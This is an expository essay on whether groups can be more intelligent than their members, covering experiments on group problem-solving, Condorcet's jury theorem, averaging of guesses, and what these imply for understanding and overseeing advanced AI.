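# Whether a group can be more intelligent than its members, and what follows for judging advanced AI

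## The question, and what people infer from it about machines

Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems, make decisions or produce knowledge, as distinct from the abilities of its members. Researchers have mostly studied when a committee, jury or firm does better than one person. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) are also interested in it because they want to know what living alongside machines more capable than any human would be like, and organisations look like a precedent.

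The group that designed the Boeing 777, a twin-engine airliner that entered service in 1995, did something that none of its members could have done alone. Glende, the programme's chief engineer for systems, wrote in *The Boeing 777* (1997) that products had become so complex and jobs so specialised that no single person understood every aspect of developing an airliner. Boeing had to coordinate 4,500 engineers, 200 suppliers and 6,500 manufacturing employees. It divided the aircraft into areas and gave the parts, plans and tools for each area to one team of engineers and staff from manufacturing, purchasing, customer service and finance. At the peak of the design effort there were 238 such teams. Engineers modelled the parts on a shared computer system and assembled them on screen, so that they could find parts that would collide before the factory made them. Other teams checked that each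 function worked across the whole aircraft, and a separate organisation checked that everything fitted in the space available. Glende reports 60 to 90 per cent fewer design changes and fitting problems than on the earlier 767. He was writing about his own employer's programme, but the example does not depend on these figures.

Several things could explain that fact. One is the amount of labour. If all 4,500 engineers had worked from the go-ahead in 1990 to the first flight in June 1994, they would have put in about 18,000 years of work, far more than one person could do in a career. Another is specialised knowledge, since an expert in wiring need not know how to form a wing panel. A third is that people check one another's work. None of these requires the organisation to have had an idea that its ablest engineer could not have had. Whether groups can also produce such ideas is a harder question,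 and much of the argument about machines depends on the answer.

### Why intelligence does not add up

Intelligence here means measured performance across many different kinds of task. This definition leaves open whether a group has a mind or any experiences. An organisation that designs airliners superbly and does nothing else well is skilled but not intelligent in this sense.

Some group achievements are easy to add up. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, a survey by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives the example of ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one. It also mentions a hospital, which treats more kinds of illness than anyone who works there, and a trivia team, which may answer more questions than any of its members. Patients can be counted, but intelligence has no comparable unit. An IQ score gives a person's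 standing relative to a reference population whose average is 100, so two people who score 100 do not together amount to one who scores 200.

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group, makes a related point with the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. It is obvious how to multiply speed and number. A person who worked ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. According to the notes, there is no obvious way to multiply the quality of thinking.

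This makes trouble for the saying that a group is more than the sum of its parts. Write *s*₁, *s*₂, … *s*ₙ for the scores of the *n* members when each works alone, and *G* for the score of the group on the same task. Taken literally, the saying means

*G* > *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ.

If two people would each answer 12 questions correctly on a 20-question quiz, their scores add up to 24. No team can score 24 out of 20, so the claim that a group can do better than the sum of its members has to be false on this quiz. If the same two people are given a single puzzle that neither can solve alone, their scores add up to zero, and the claim is true if they solve it together, even by luck. Both results come from the scoring method and reveal very little about the group. To be testable, the claim has to compare the group with a standard it might or might not reach, such as its average member, its best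 member, or the same people working separately.

### Aristotle's feast

The idea that a group can outdo its best members is at least as old as Aristotle's *Politics*. In a passage that Hatzistavrou translates and analyses in *Aristotle on the Authority of the Many* (2021), Aristotle asks whether the many or the few best citizens should hold power in a city. He suggests that the many, though none of them is outstanding, may together be better than the few best, just as a feast that many people contribute to is better than one that a single person pays for.

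Modern readers often take the feast for a potluck. Each guest brings a different dish, and by analogy each citizen brings a different piece of knowledge or point of view. Jeremy Waldron and Josiah Ober read the passage this way. Melissa Lane and Daniela Cammack doubt that Aristotle had variety in mind. They read the comparison as one of quantity, in which the many can simply spend more than one host could. The Greek supports both readings. The word for the shared feast usually describes meals of different dishes, but Aristotle contrasts that feast with a meal that one person pays for, not with one that a single person cooks. Hatzistavrou points out that the expense reading requires uniform units of political ability that could be measured and added like money, so it faces the same difficulty as adding up intelligence.

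Hatzistavrou settles on the potluck reading because Aristotle says the many are better judges of music and poetry, since different people judge different parts of a work and together they judge the whole. His version is more modest than the popular one, because Aristotle explicitly limits the claim to certain multitudes. On his reading, these multitudes have more experience than the best citizens but less political understanding, both individually and as a group. Their advantage comes from combining separate judgements, which requires no discussion. If he is right, a group can decide better than its best members while understanding less than they do, so a crowd might make good decisions about a machine without understanding it well.

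### Three ways to be superintelligent

The same puzzle came up in discussions of machines. In *Emergences* (2019), the computer scientist Danny Hillis traces his interest in AI to the broader question of how interactions among many simple things give rise to something more complicated. His examples include chemicals that organised themselves into life and single cells that became multicellular organisms. He says he has no answers to the question. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the vocabulary for most of the later debate. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished three forms that an intellect far beyond the human level could take.

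*Speed superintelligence*, a wiki entry by Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a speed superintelligence as one that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. An example would be a machine that wrote an operating system in one minute but had no better ideas than a good programmer.

Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system across many very general domains. It does best on work that can be split into parts and done in parallel, and its builders can improve it by adding members or organising them better. A corporation that designs every part of a smartphone is a similar system on a much smaller scale. However, AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, explains that Bostrom reserves the term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than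 present human groups.

Quality superintelligence is the form with no obvious counterpart among organisations. In *Quality superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo describe it as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. The usual comparison is with other animals. Chimpanzees, for example, could not do algebra even if they had more time or worked in larger groups. AISafety.info gives the human example of Einstein, suggesting that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity without him.

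Nobody has run that experiment, and people who discuss it disagree about how far numbers and organisation can make up for a lack of quality. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* notes that the world now has perhaps a thousand times as many trained composers as it had in the eighteenth century, but not a thousand Mozarts. The commenter blames poor organisation, saying that science and the arts cannot absorb most of what their members produce. Another replies that the same pattern would appear even in a well-run science, because earlier generations had already made the easy discoveries. A reader of the AISafety.info article sees no reason why human-level minds, organised cleverly enough, could not match a deeper mind. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom holds that the three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly, but that each could eventually lead to the others.

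### Three inferences about machines

People draw three conclusions about advanced AI from the achievements of groups, and accepting one doesn't logically require accepting the others.

1. Organisations are already superhuman and people live with them, so advanced AI is a familiar problem.

*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* gives the reassuring version. It counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation, and calls the whole intelligent because economists routinely model organisations as having preferences and because organisations have great power to achieve what they prefer. It also reports that Luke Muehlhauser at the time doubted that organisations should count as intelligences, because they are less versatile than human beings. AI Impacts takes a middle position. It treats institutions as historical examples of people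 creating, and trying to control, intelligences that outperform individuals, but warns that the similarity is limited. For instance, a fence can confine people but is much less reliable against software that can spread between machines.

Others accept the comparison and find it alarming. The novelist Charles Stross has compared corporations to slow-motion versions of the "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that consumes the world in pursuit of one arbitrary goal. In the online discussion *Dude you broke the future*, a reader objected that corporations, unlike the imaginary AI, adjust to other corporations and to the society around them. AISafety.info calls corporations superintelligent only in a limited sense, because they lack both the speed and the quality of thought that an AI might have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn of the dangers of advanced AI, rejects the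 comparison altogether.

2. Many people together can understand a machine that no individual can.

The premise comes from engineering, where groups build systems that no single member fully understands. IEEE Spectrum's *Who can hold 2 billion transistors in his head at once* describes chip designers whose software contains rules learned by many other engineers, intricacies that "none of them know except collectively". *Nobody knows how the whole system works* (2026) agrees with Bucciarelli that telephony rests on so many layers, in so many places, that no one person can ever understand it. Yet telephones work, and engineers repair them. People then extend this from systems designed piece by piece to AI models, which acquire their abilities in training.

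A recent episode in mathematics gives the inference some support. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The same day nine mathematicians published a paper that verified the argument and put it into terms their colleagues could follow. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, concludes from this that a machine's proof becomes usable knowledge only where a trained community exists to receive it. However, the nine came to understand the proof, not the model that had found it. Park also writes that no community of mathematicians will make humanity equal to an artificial superintelligence.

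The case against comes chiefly from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues that some accurate explanations of a superintelligent system's decisions would be too complex for any human to understand. He reasons throughout from what one person can understand, and does not discuss whether people might pool their understanding.

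3. Many people together can control a machine more capable than each of them.

Institutions again provide a precedent, since shareholders, regulators and courts constrain firms whose workings no judge or shareholder could fully understand. Replying to a critic under the AI Impacts article, a commenter hopes that history will yield cases in which people constrained an institution before it became more capable than they were. Park's proposals would involve many human checkers in overseeing AI. He wants public institutions where mathematicians, statisticians and computer scientists can examine the most advanced models independently of the companies that build them. He also wants AI systems to state the claims behind an important decision in a formal language, with proofs or certificates that separate software and human auditors can check. An auditor could then test a claim without trusting the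 system's account of why it is right, though Park concedes that a valid proof may still rest on false premises or serve the wrong objective.

He is much less hopeful about the long run, and warns against believing that rules written by weaker minds will permanently bind a mind that understands those rules better than their authors do. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) links the loss of control directly to the failure of understanding. It quotes the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, who expects that people who cannot comprehend a machine's thoughts will be unable to sort out the consequences when its interests conflict with theirs. AI Impacts leaves open, as a research question, whether the methods people use to control institutions work only because they limit the institutions' abilities, or whether some keep working as the group they restrain becomes more intelligent.

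## Choosing what to compare the group with

A group can outperform its members by one standard but not by another, even on the same test. Suppose three people first work alone on a test of ten problems. A solves problems 1 to 6, B solves problems 4 to 8, and C solves problems 1, 2 and 9. Nobody solves problem 10. The three then work on the test together and hand in one set of answers.

### From the average member to the unsolved problem

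The easiest standard to beat is the average member. A, B and C score 6, 5 and 3, so their average is 4.67. A group that beats this average shows weak synergy. The best member is A, with 6, and a group that beats A shows strong synergy. *Collective intelligence in teams* (Janssens, Meslec and Leenders, 2022) identifies two main branches of research on intelligent teams. One uses these two comparisons, and the other looks for a general ability that shows up across many tasks.

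A nominal group, which is the same people working separately, is harder to beat. It gets credit for every problem that at least one of them solves. A, B and C solve problems 1 to 9 between them, so their nominal group scores 9. The most demanding standard is to solve a problem that no member could solve alone, which here is problem 10.

| Standard | To beat | Group scores 5 | Group scores 7 | Group scores 10 |
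|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average member | 4.67 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Best member | 6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nominal group | 9 | No | No | Yes |
| Problem no member solved | Problem 10 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |

If the group scores 5, it would have done better to hand in A's answers. If it scores 7, it has beaten A but failed to use at least two correct answers that its members had already found. It could reach 7 by accepting all of A's answers and C's answer to problem 9, so strong synergy does not require anyone to have a new idea. Only a score of 10 guarantees that the group solved a problem that no member had solved alone, and on a multiple-choice test even that could be luck. A group could also score 7 by solving problems 1 to 6 and problem 10, so the total alone may not show that it solved something new.

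None of these standards accounts for working time. If everyone worked alone for an hour and the group then met for an hour, the meeting took three hours of labour and A's attempt took one. The standard of equal effort gives one person the group's total working hours. Its place in the order above depends on the problems. With three hours, A might solve nine problems through persistence, or might still solve only six because the others require facts that only B and C know. This comparison is impossible for the Boeing 777, which took more working hours than one engineer has in a lifetime.

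Using the best member as the standard is also less simple than it looks. A manager can give the work to A only if she knows beforehand that A is the best. If she identifies A from the results of the same test, A's score of 6 may be partly luck, so the group may have to beat A's luck as well as A's skill. The more members a group has, the more likely it is that one of them scored well by luck.

Whether a group seems more intelligent than its members can depend on whether it is compared with its average member or its best one. In one experiment in *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, 79 groups with a mean size of four beat their average member by a mean of 9.80 points and their best member by 0.01. The gap between group and best member had a standard deviation of 9.63, so many groups clearly beat their best member and many fell well short. The experiment compared four ways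 of reaching a decision and found no reliable difference among them.

### What pooling alone can do

In *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, Lorge and Solomon (1955) worked out how well groups should do if only ability matters. A Eureka problem is a puzzle whose solution everyone recognises as soon as somebody proposes it.

Let *p* be the probability that one person solves the puzzle. That person fails with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* people work independently, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one of them succeeds is

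*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 4, the probability that everyone fails is 0.7⁴, or 0.24, so *P* is 0.76. A group of four that solves 60 per cent of such puzzles is twice as successful as its average member, but still falls 16 percentage points short of what four people working separately would be expected to solve between them. Hoppe, who tested the model in two experiments for the thesis *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*, infers from the model that groups can be superior without benefiting from interaction.

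The formula holds even when members differ in ability, as long as people are assigned to groups at random. Suppose 30 per cent of people always solve the puzzle and the rest never do. A random group of four then contains at least one solver with probability 0.76. But an organiser who knew which people were solvers could put one in every group, and every group could then succeed. So a hand-picked team may beat the formula because of how its members were chosen.

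Applying the formula to each problem separately is also important. If a test has equal numbers of easy and hard problems, and 60 per cent of individuals solve each easy problem while nobody solves any of the hard ones, the average success rate is again 30 per cent. A nominal group of four would solve about 97 per cent of the easy problems and none of the hard ones, or 49 per cent overall. A group that solved 60 per cent of all the problems would therefore beat its nominal group on this test, although the same score was below the nominal group's when every problem was equally hard.

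In Lorge and Solomon's other model, a puzzle has several stages, and the group needs someone who can do each stage, but not necessarily the same person. If a puzzle has two equally hard and independent stages, someone who solves the whole puzzle with probability 0.3 gets through each stage with probability √0.3, or about 0.55. Four such people together get through each stage with probability 0.96 and through both with probability 0.92. This is well above the 0.76 probability that at least one of them solves the whole puzzle alone, because one member can continue from the point where another is stuck. The members have to tell each other their intermediate results, so this is no longer a nominal group, but none of them has to think of anything they couldn't have thought of alone. A group may therefore solve a problem that no member could solve alone, just by combining abilities its members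 already had.

### Shaw's puzzles

Lorge and Solomon developed their models to re-examine an experiment that social scientists often cited as proof that groups solve problems better than individuals. Marjorie Shaw had published it in 1932 as *A Comparison of Individuals and Small Groups in the Rational Solution of Complex Problems*. She gave three puzzles to 21 students working alone and to five groups of four. Two were river-crossing puzzles, in which a party must cross in a small boat without leaving certain people together on either bank. The third required moving a stack of discs according to fixed rules.

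The individuals produced 5 correct solutions in 63 attempts, or 8 per cent, and the groups produced 8 in 15, or 53 per cent. Shaw thought that interaction explained the difference. She had noticed that group members rejected each other's wrong suggestions more often than their own, a check that people working alone did not have.

Applying the nominal-group formula to her figures gives the following:

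| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Groups that solved it | Predicted from pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One river crossing | 3 of 21 | 3 of 5 | 2.3 of 5 |
| Other river crossing | 0 of 21 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Discs | 2 of 21 | 2 of 5 | 1.6 of 5 |

On two of the puzzles, the number of groups that succeeded exceeded the prediction by less than one, which could easily be chance. The river crossing that no individual solved looks like better evidence for interaction, but zero successes among 21 people do not show that the true rate is zero. If 13 per cent of students could solve the puzzle, a sample of 21 would contain no solver about one time in twenty, and groups of four would succeed 43 per cent of the time. The puzzle also has many steps, so members could have helped each other past different obstacles, as in the model with stages.

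Lorge and Solomon concluded that groups behaving as their models assume could have produced Shaw's data. Her groups solved more puzzles than her individuals, and their members rejected one another's errors, but she could no longer infer that rejecting errors was why the groups did better. With only five groups, the experiment could not show that correcting errors had achieved more than pooling would have. It also could not show that interaction was useless, because a member who has found the solution still has to convince the rest.

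Other researchers took up the method. In *Models for the Classification of Problems and the Prediction of Group Problem-Solving* (1961), for example, Davis tried to predict how 23 groups would do on word puzzles from the results of people who had worked alone.

### Steiner's task types and process loss

Pooling gives the right baseline for a puzzle that one member can solve for the whole group, but other tasks need other baselines. In *Group Process and Productivity* (1972), the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified tasks by how members' contributions combine.

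- On an additive task the group's result is the sum of the contributions, as when several people clear snow from a road.
- On a disjunctive task one success is enough, so a group can do as well as its best member. Shaw's puzzles are of this kind if they have only one stage.
- On a conjunctive task everybody has to succeed, so the group does only as well as its weakest member. A party of climbers roped together moves at the pace of the slowest.

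The same group can perform well or badly depending on the type of task. If each member succeeds independently with probability 0.9, a group of four is almost certain to succeed at a disjunctive task, which needs only one member to succeed, and adding members makes success even more likely. At a conjunctive task, which needs every member to succeed, the group's probability of success is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and it falls to about 0.35 for a group of ten. If the group can divide a conjunctive task, it can reduce this problem by giving the easiest part to its weakest member.

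Steiner called the best result that the members' abilities allow the group's potential productivity. What the group actually achieves is

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss.

In the ten-problem test, a group that scores 7 has a process loss of 2. In the example with four people and *p* = 0.3, the loss is 16 percentage points. Process loss comes from poor coordination, as when two people do the same work or nobody listens to the member who is right, and from poor motivation, as when people let others do the work. Working together can also increase motivation. The psychologist Otto Köhler reported in 1926 that weaker members tried harder to keep up with the rest, and later researchers have found this effect mainly on conjunctive tasks.

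Brainstorming is the best-known example of people doing worse as a group than they would separately. People's ideas roughly add up, once duplicates are removed, so a group should be able to list at least as many as its members would alone. But Janssens and colleagues cite an experiment in which 12 groups of Yale undergraduates produced significantly fewer ideas than the pooled lists of people who had worked alone.

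### Whole tests and single questions

Larry Michaelsen, Warren Watson and Robert Black reported one of the strongest results in favour of groups in *A Realistic Test of Individual versus Group Consensus Decision Making* (1989). Students in ordinary courses took a test of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions alone, then immediately took it again in groups. Both scores counted towards the course grade, so students had reason to try hard both times. Of the 222 groups, 215 scored higher than their best member.

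This is strong synergy in 97 per cent of groups. In 1992 Scott Tindale and James Larson objected that Michaelsen and his colleagues should have compared answers question by question instead of comparing total scores. The best student in a group rarely knows every answer that the others know, so the group can beat her total by accepting her answers to most questions and theirs to the rest, as in the group that combined A's answers with C's answer to problem 9. A real bonus from interaction would be a correct answer to a question that every member had got wrong.

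Tindale and Larson used a baseline called "truth wins", which assumes that a group answers a question correctly if at least one member did so alone. This is the nominal group again, with the members' actual answers in place of probabilities. The groups never did as well as this baseline predicted. Mark Stasson and Scott Bradshaw reached a similar conclusion in 1995, finding a bonus in total scores that disappeared when they looked at individual questions.

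Both sides were right about their own comparison, since Michaelsen's groups beat their best members but also failed to use everything their members knew. The total-score result is useful to a teacher deciding whether students should work together, because nobody could have combined the right answers without knowing which student was right about which question. It's much weaker evidence that groups have ideas their members couldn't have alone. The groups were also answering questions they had just seen, so to compare them with individuals at equal effort, the researchers would have had to let some students retake the test alone.

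### Groups that beat the best individual

The objection to total scores is weaker for the task that Patrick Laughlin and three colleagues used in *Groups Perform Better Than the Best Individuals on Letters-to-Numbers Problems* (2006). They asked people to crack a code in which each of ten letters stood for a different digit. On each turn, the solvers proposed a sum written in letters, such as A + D, and received the answer in letters. They then guessed the value of one letter, learned whether they were right, and proposed a complete code. Solvers who cracked the code in fewer turns were counted as performing better.

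The experiment compared individuals with 40 groups of each size from two to five. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer turns than the best of an equal number of individuals. Pairs did not beat the better of two individuals, and groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. The larger groups also proposed more complex sums, which let them learn more from each turn.

Each solver gets a single score for the whole code, so the best of three individuals is also the nominal group of three. A group could not win by collecting correct answers to separate questions. This makes the result stronger than Michaelsen's, but it doesn't show how the groups won. Cracking the code takes several kinds of insight, and members may have contributed different ones, as Lorge and Solomon's model with stages would predict. Counting turns also leaves out labour. Five people who save a few turns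 may have spent several times as many working hours as one person would have.

The advantage does not extend to all problems with a demonstrable answer. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, an earlier set of experiments on inferring a general rule from evidence, groups did as well as the best individuals but no better. As more information became available, hypotheses that emerged only in the group made up a growing share of the groups' proposals, but very few of them were correct. A group therefore does not necessarily improve on its members when it proposes something none of them would have.

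### How complexity changes the balance

One might expect groups to do best on complicated tasks, where there is more work to divide. But it is hard to make a task more complicated without turning it into a different task. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) did this with a problem in which people assign students to rooms. Each student values each room differently, and the solver tries to maximize the total value while obeying rules such as "B and E must be neighbours". An easy version had six students, four rooms and two rules, and a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules.

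In the first phase, 1,200 people worked on five of these problems alone. In the second, 828 of them worked on five more, either alone or in groups of three. Group members could move different students at the same time and send each other text messages. Almaatouq and colleagues used the first phase to identify the highest-scoring, fastest and most efficient individuals, so a manager could have picked their "best member" in advance. They compared the groups with individuals of similar measured ability, not with the groups' own members.

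The results depended on what counted as success:

- In solution quality, the groups beat a randomly chosen individual at every level of complexity but scored slightly below the highest-scoring one. Both differences were small.
- In speed, groups were slower than the fastest individual on simple problems and equally fast on the most complex.
- In efficiency, meaning the score divided by the minutes taken, groups did much worse than the best individuals on simple problems and better than all of them on the most complex.

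Because the software recorded every move, the researchers could see where groups gained and lost time. Groups found a first solution sooner than individuals at every level, and on complex problems they also reached their best solution sooner. But they then spent longer looking for a better one and agreeing to submit. These losses were about the same for simple and complex problems, while the gains grew with complexity and exceeded the losses on hard problems. Groups also failed to submit the best solution they had found about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for the highest-scoring individuals, which is a clear case of process loss.

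The finding on efficiency measures it per minute of elapsed time, during which a group of three uses three minutes of labour. To match an individual per hour of labour, the group would have to reach the same score in a third of the time. Someone allocating supplies after an earthquake might reasonably care only about elapsed time, but an employer deciding whether to put three people on one problem or on three separate ones would have to count the hours of labour.

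A companion paper, *The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2023), found that members' average skill predicted a group's performance on this task better than all the other characteristics studied combined. Those included the variety of skill in the group and the members' ability to read other people's emotions. Any improvement in the solution from more communication was too small to justify the extra time. Groups whose members took turns were considerably faster.

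*Better together* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026), a smaller online study of the same kind of problem, found the opposite pattern for complexity. Working together improved scores on simple problems and reduced them on complex ones. Group members could speak to each other as well as exchange nonverbal signals. This is weak evidence against the earlier result, because the study tested only 85 of a planned 152 people and had only seven groups of three at each level of complexity. Its complex problem was also much smaller, with eight students, six rooms and eight rules, compared with 18 students and 18 rules in the earlier experiment. Still, the study suggests that the level of complexity at which working in a group starts to help may depend on how the members communicate.

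### Why one task is not enough

The larger doubt is whether results from the room-assignment task apply to other tasks. *The Task Space*, a paper in *Management Science*, describes a single experiment on 20 tasks, each at three levels of complexity. The 1,231 participants worked alone, in threes or in sixes. Groups beat a randomly chosen individual in 93 per cent of the 120 combinations of task, complexity and group size, and beat the best of an equal number of people working alone in 26 per cent. Results ranged from groups doing 60 per cent better than the best individual to doing three times worse.

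The familiar categories of task did little to explain this spread. Building words and writing advertisements both count as generating ideas, but groups beat the best individual only at building words. The experiment confirmed that small groups gain more over the average individual as room assignment tasks become more complex. In Whac-a-Mole, a game in which players hit targets as they pop up, that advantage shrank with complexity. A researcher who had studied only one of these two tasks could reasonably have concluded that complexity generally increases a group's advantage, or that it generally reduces it, depending on the task.

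*The Task Space* did better by describing each task along 24 dimensions, such as whether people can divide the work and whether they can verify an answer. A statistical model using these dimensions predicted group performance on five tasks not used to build it more accurately than a model based on the traditional categories. But the tasks all came from laboratories, had clear goals and lasted minutes, so even this experiment provides little direct evidence about an aircraft manufacturer or a scientific field.

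### Checking a claim that a group beat its members

1. Find the standard of comparison. If the claim is only that a group did better than "individuals", assume that it means the average member until you find otherwise.
2. If the comparison is with the best member, check whether the researchers picked that person in advance or from the results of the same test.
3. Work out what the same people would have achieved separately. If you know who solved what, count every problem that at least one member solved. If you know only success rates and one success is enough, use 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ for each problem.
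4. If the group solved something that no member had solved, look for luck, a second attempt, or separate pieces that different members already had.
5. Add up the hours, and ask what one capable person would have done with all of them.
6. Count the tasks. A result from one task is a result about that task until someone repeats it on others.

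## Finding where a group's advantage comes from

How a group earned its score matters to anyone who wants to repeat the result with other people or on another task, and the score alone does not show this. New members who all make the same error will add little to a group that succeeded because its members' errors cancelled out, but they may add a great deal to one that succeeded by dividing up the work.

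### Voting

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, worked out when a majority vote is more reliable than a single voter. His jury theorem applies to a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Every member has the same probability *p* of voting correctly, and the votes are independent, so learning that one member is right doesn't change the chance that another is. For an odd number of members *n*, the majority is right with probability

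*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of *n*, and the sum runs over every *k* larger than *n*/2. If *p* is above one half, *P* rises as the group grows and approaches certainty.

If three members are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648. With eleven members this probability is about 0.75, and with 101 it is about 0.98.

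When members are usually right, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority vote. Two members added to a group that has already voted can change the result only if the majority was ahead by a single vote and both of them vote against it. They then either correct a wrong majority or overturn a right one. If each member is right with probability *p*, the odds that the change is a correction are *p* to 1 − *p*, or three to two when *p* is 0.6. If members are usually wrong, the odds favour overturning a right majority, and larger groups do worse. When each member is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right with probability 0.352, in a group of eleven with probability 0.25, and in a group of 101 with probability 0.02.

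Anyone who appeals to the theorem therefore has to show that the members do better than a coin toss on the question at hand. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) proves that an arbitrary sequence of voters, chosen without evidence of competence, will almost surely not become infallible as it grows.

Large differences in ability also weaken the case for voting. If one member is right 90 per cent of the time and two others 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.79, so the group would do better to let the ablest member decide alone. If the ablest is right 70 per cent of the time and has four colleagues who are right 60 per cent of the time, the majority reaches 0.72 and narrowly beats her. We can learn little from an average above one half about which members deserve the credit. Three members who are always right and two who are always wrong have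 an average of 0.6 and a majority that never errs. *More, better or different?* (2024) remarks that one can hardly attribute the success of juries of this kind to their weaker members.

Under Condorcet's assumptions, once the votes are in, the majority's chance of being right depends on its margin, not on the size of the group. If each member is right with probability *p*, a majority that wins by *d* votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵈ). *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time. Before anyone sees the votes, their majority has a 0.938 chance of being right. After an 8–6 split the chance is 0.845, the same as when two such advisers agree.

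### When voters make the same mistakes

A secret ballot prevents voters from influencing each other, but it does not make their votes independent. Jurors who hear the same lying witness are likely to make the same mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists other influences that voters can share, including concepts, methods, and a hot or noisy room.

Treating votes as independent once the evidence is fixed saves the theorem only if members are right more often than wrong whatever the evidence is, and people are usually wrong when the evidence misleads them. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version in 2013 that allows for misleading evidence. In their version a larger group is still more reliable, but its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence points the right way, plus half the probability that it points neither way.

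Suppose the evidence is helpful in three cases out of four and misleading in the fourth. If each member is right 70 per cent of the time when the evidence is helpful and 30 per cent of the time when it is misleading, each is still right 60 per cent of the time overall.

| Members | Right 60% of the time, independent votes | Right 40% of the time, independent votes | Right 60% of the time, shared evidence misleads in a quarter of cases |
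|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.75 |

Shared evidence hardly makes a difference in a group of three. In a group of 101, it accounts for almost all the remaining errors, and a million members with the same evidence would do no better. Adding members would help only if they brought new evidence from other sources.

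People can also copy each other. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) reviews several models of this. If many voters follow one opinion leader, the vote largely reproduces the leader's judgement. If people vote in turn and can see earlier votes, later voters may reasonably ignore their own information and follow the apparent consensus, so a few early mistakes can spread through the whole group. In the paper's own model, voters with no information of their own repeatedly imitate or contradict the people they meet, while a few leaders never change their minds. When voters end up right more often than not, the majority is more likely to be right than a randomly chosen voter. But the majority can still be less accurate than if voters had listened only to the leaders and not to each other.

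Voting helps a group when its members make different mistakes. If three members each get a different one of three questions wrong, each scores two, but the majority gets all three right. If they all get the same question wrong, the majority also scores two. But voting cannot outdo the nominal group, which is credited with any right answer a member gives, because a majority is correct only if at least one member is. Voting does worse than the nominal group when the only member with the right answer is outvoted.

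### Averaging guesses

When the answer is a quantity, a group can average its members' guesses instead of voting. In a classic example, about 800 people guessed the weight of an ox at a country fair in Plymouth in 1906. The statistician Francis Galton found that the median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198.

An identity that holds for any set of guesses explains part of this success:

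squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses.

The variance here is the mean squared difference between the guesses and their average. To prove the identity, we write each person's error as the error of the average guess plus the difference between that person's guess and the average. Squaring this and taking the mean over everyone gives the identity, because the differences from the average add up to zero and so the cross terms vanish.

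Suppose the true value is 100 and the guesses are 80, 110 and 125. Their average is 105, so its squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The guesses lie 25 below, 5 above and 20 above their average, so their variance is (625 + 25 + 400)/3, or 350. Subtracting this variance from the average individual squared error, 375 − 350, gives 25, the squared error of the group's average.

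Since a variance is never negative, the squared error of the average guess can never exceed the members' average squared error. This guarantee of weak synergy does not require the members to be competent or independent, and it would hold even for guesses from a random number generator. But the average is not guaranteed to do as well as the best member. In the example, it beats the closest guess, 110. If the first person had guessed 101 instead of 80, the average would have been 112, with a squared error of 144 compared with that person's 1. The average can beat the closest guess only if some people guess too high and others too low.

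Greater disagreement makes a group's average more accurate only if it raises the variance by more than it raises the average squared error. Changing a guess usually changes both. If the person who guessed 110 had made a worse guess of 200, the variance would have risen from 350 to 2,450, but the average squared error would have risen from 375 to 3,675. The group's average would then have been 135, with a squared error of 1,225 instead of 25.

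The identity describes guesses that people have already made. To predict what more guessers would add, one has to know how far their errors move together. Suppose the guesses are right on average, each has variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The sum of *n* guesses contains *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of size ρσ². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

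σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*).

If ρ is zero, ten people reduce the variance to a tenth of σ² and a hundred people to a hundredth. If ρ is 0.3, ten people reduce it to 0.37σ² and a hundred to 0.307σ². Adding more people never brings it below 0.3σ², so an unlimited crowd is about as accurate as three or four independent people. Any bias that everyone shares adds further error, which averaging does not reduce. The same limit applies to copies of one AI model, because their common training may lead them to the same errors.

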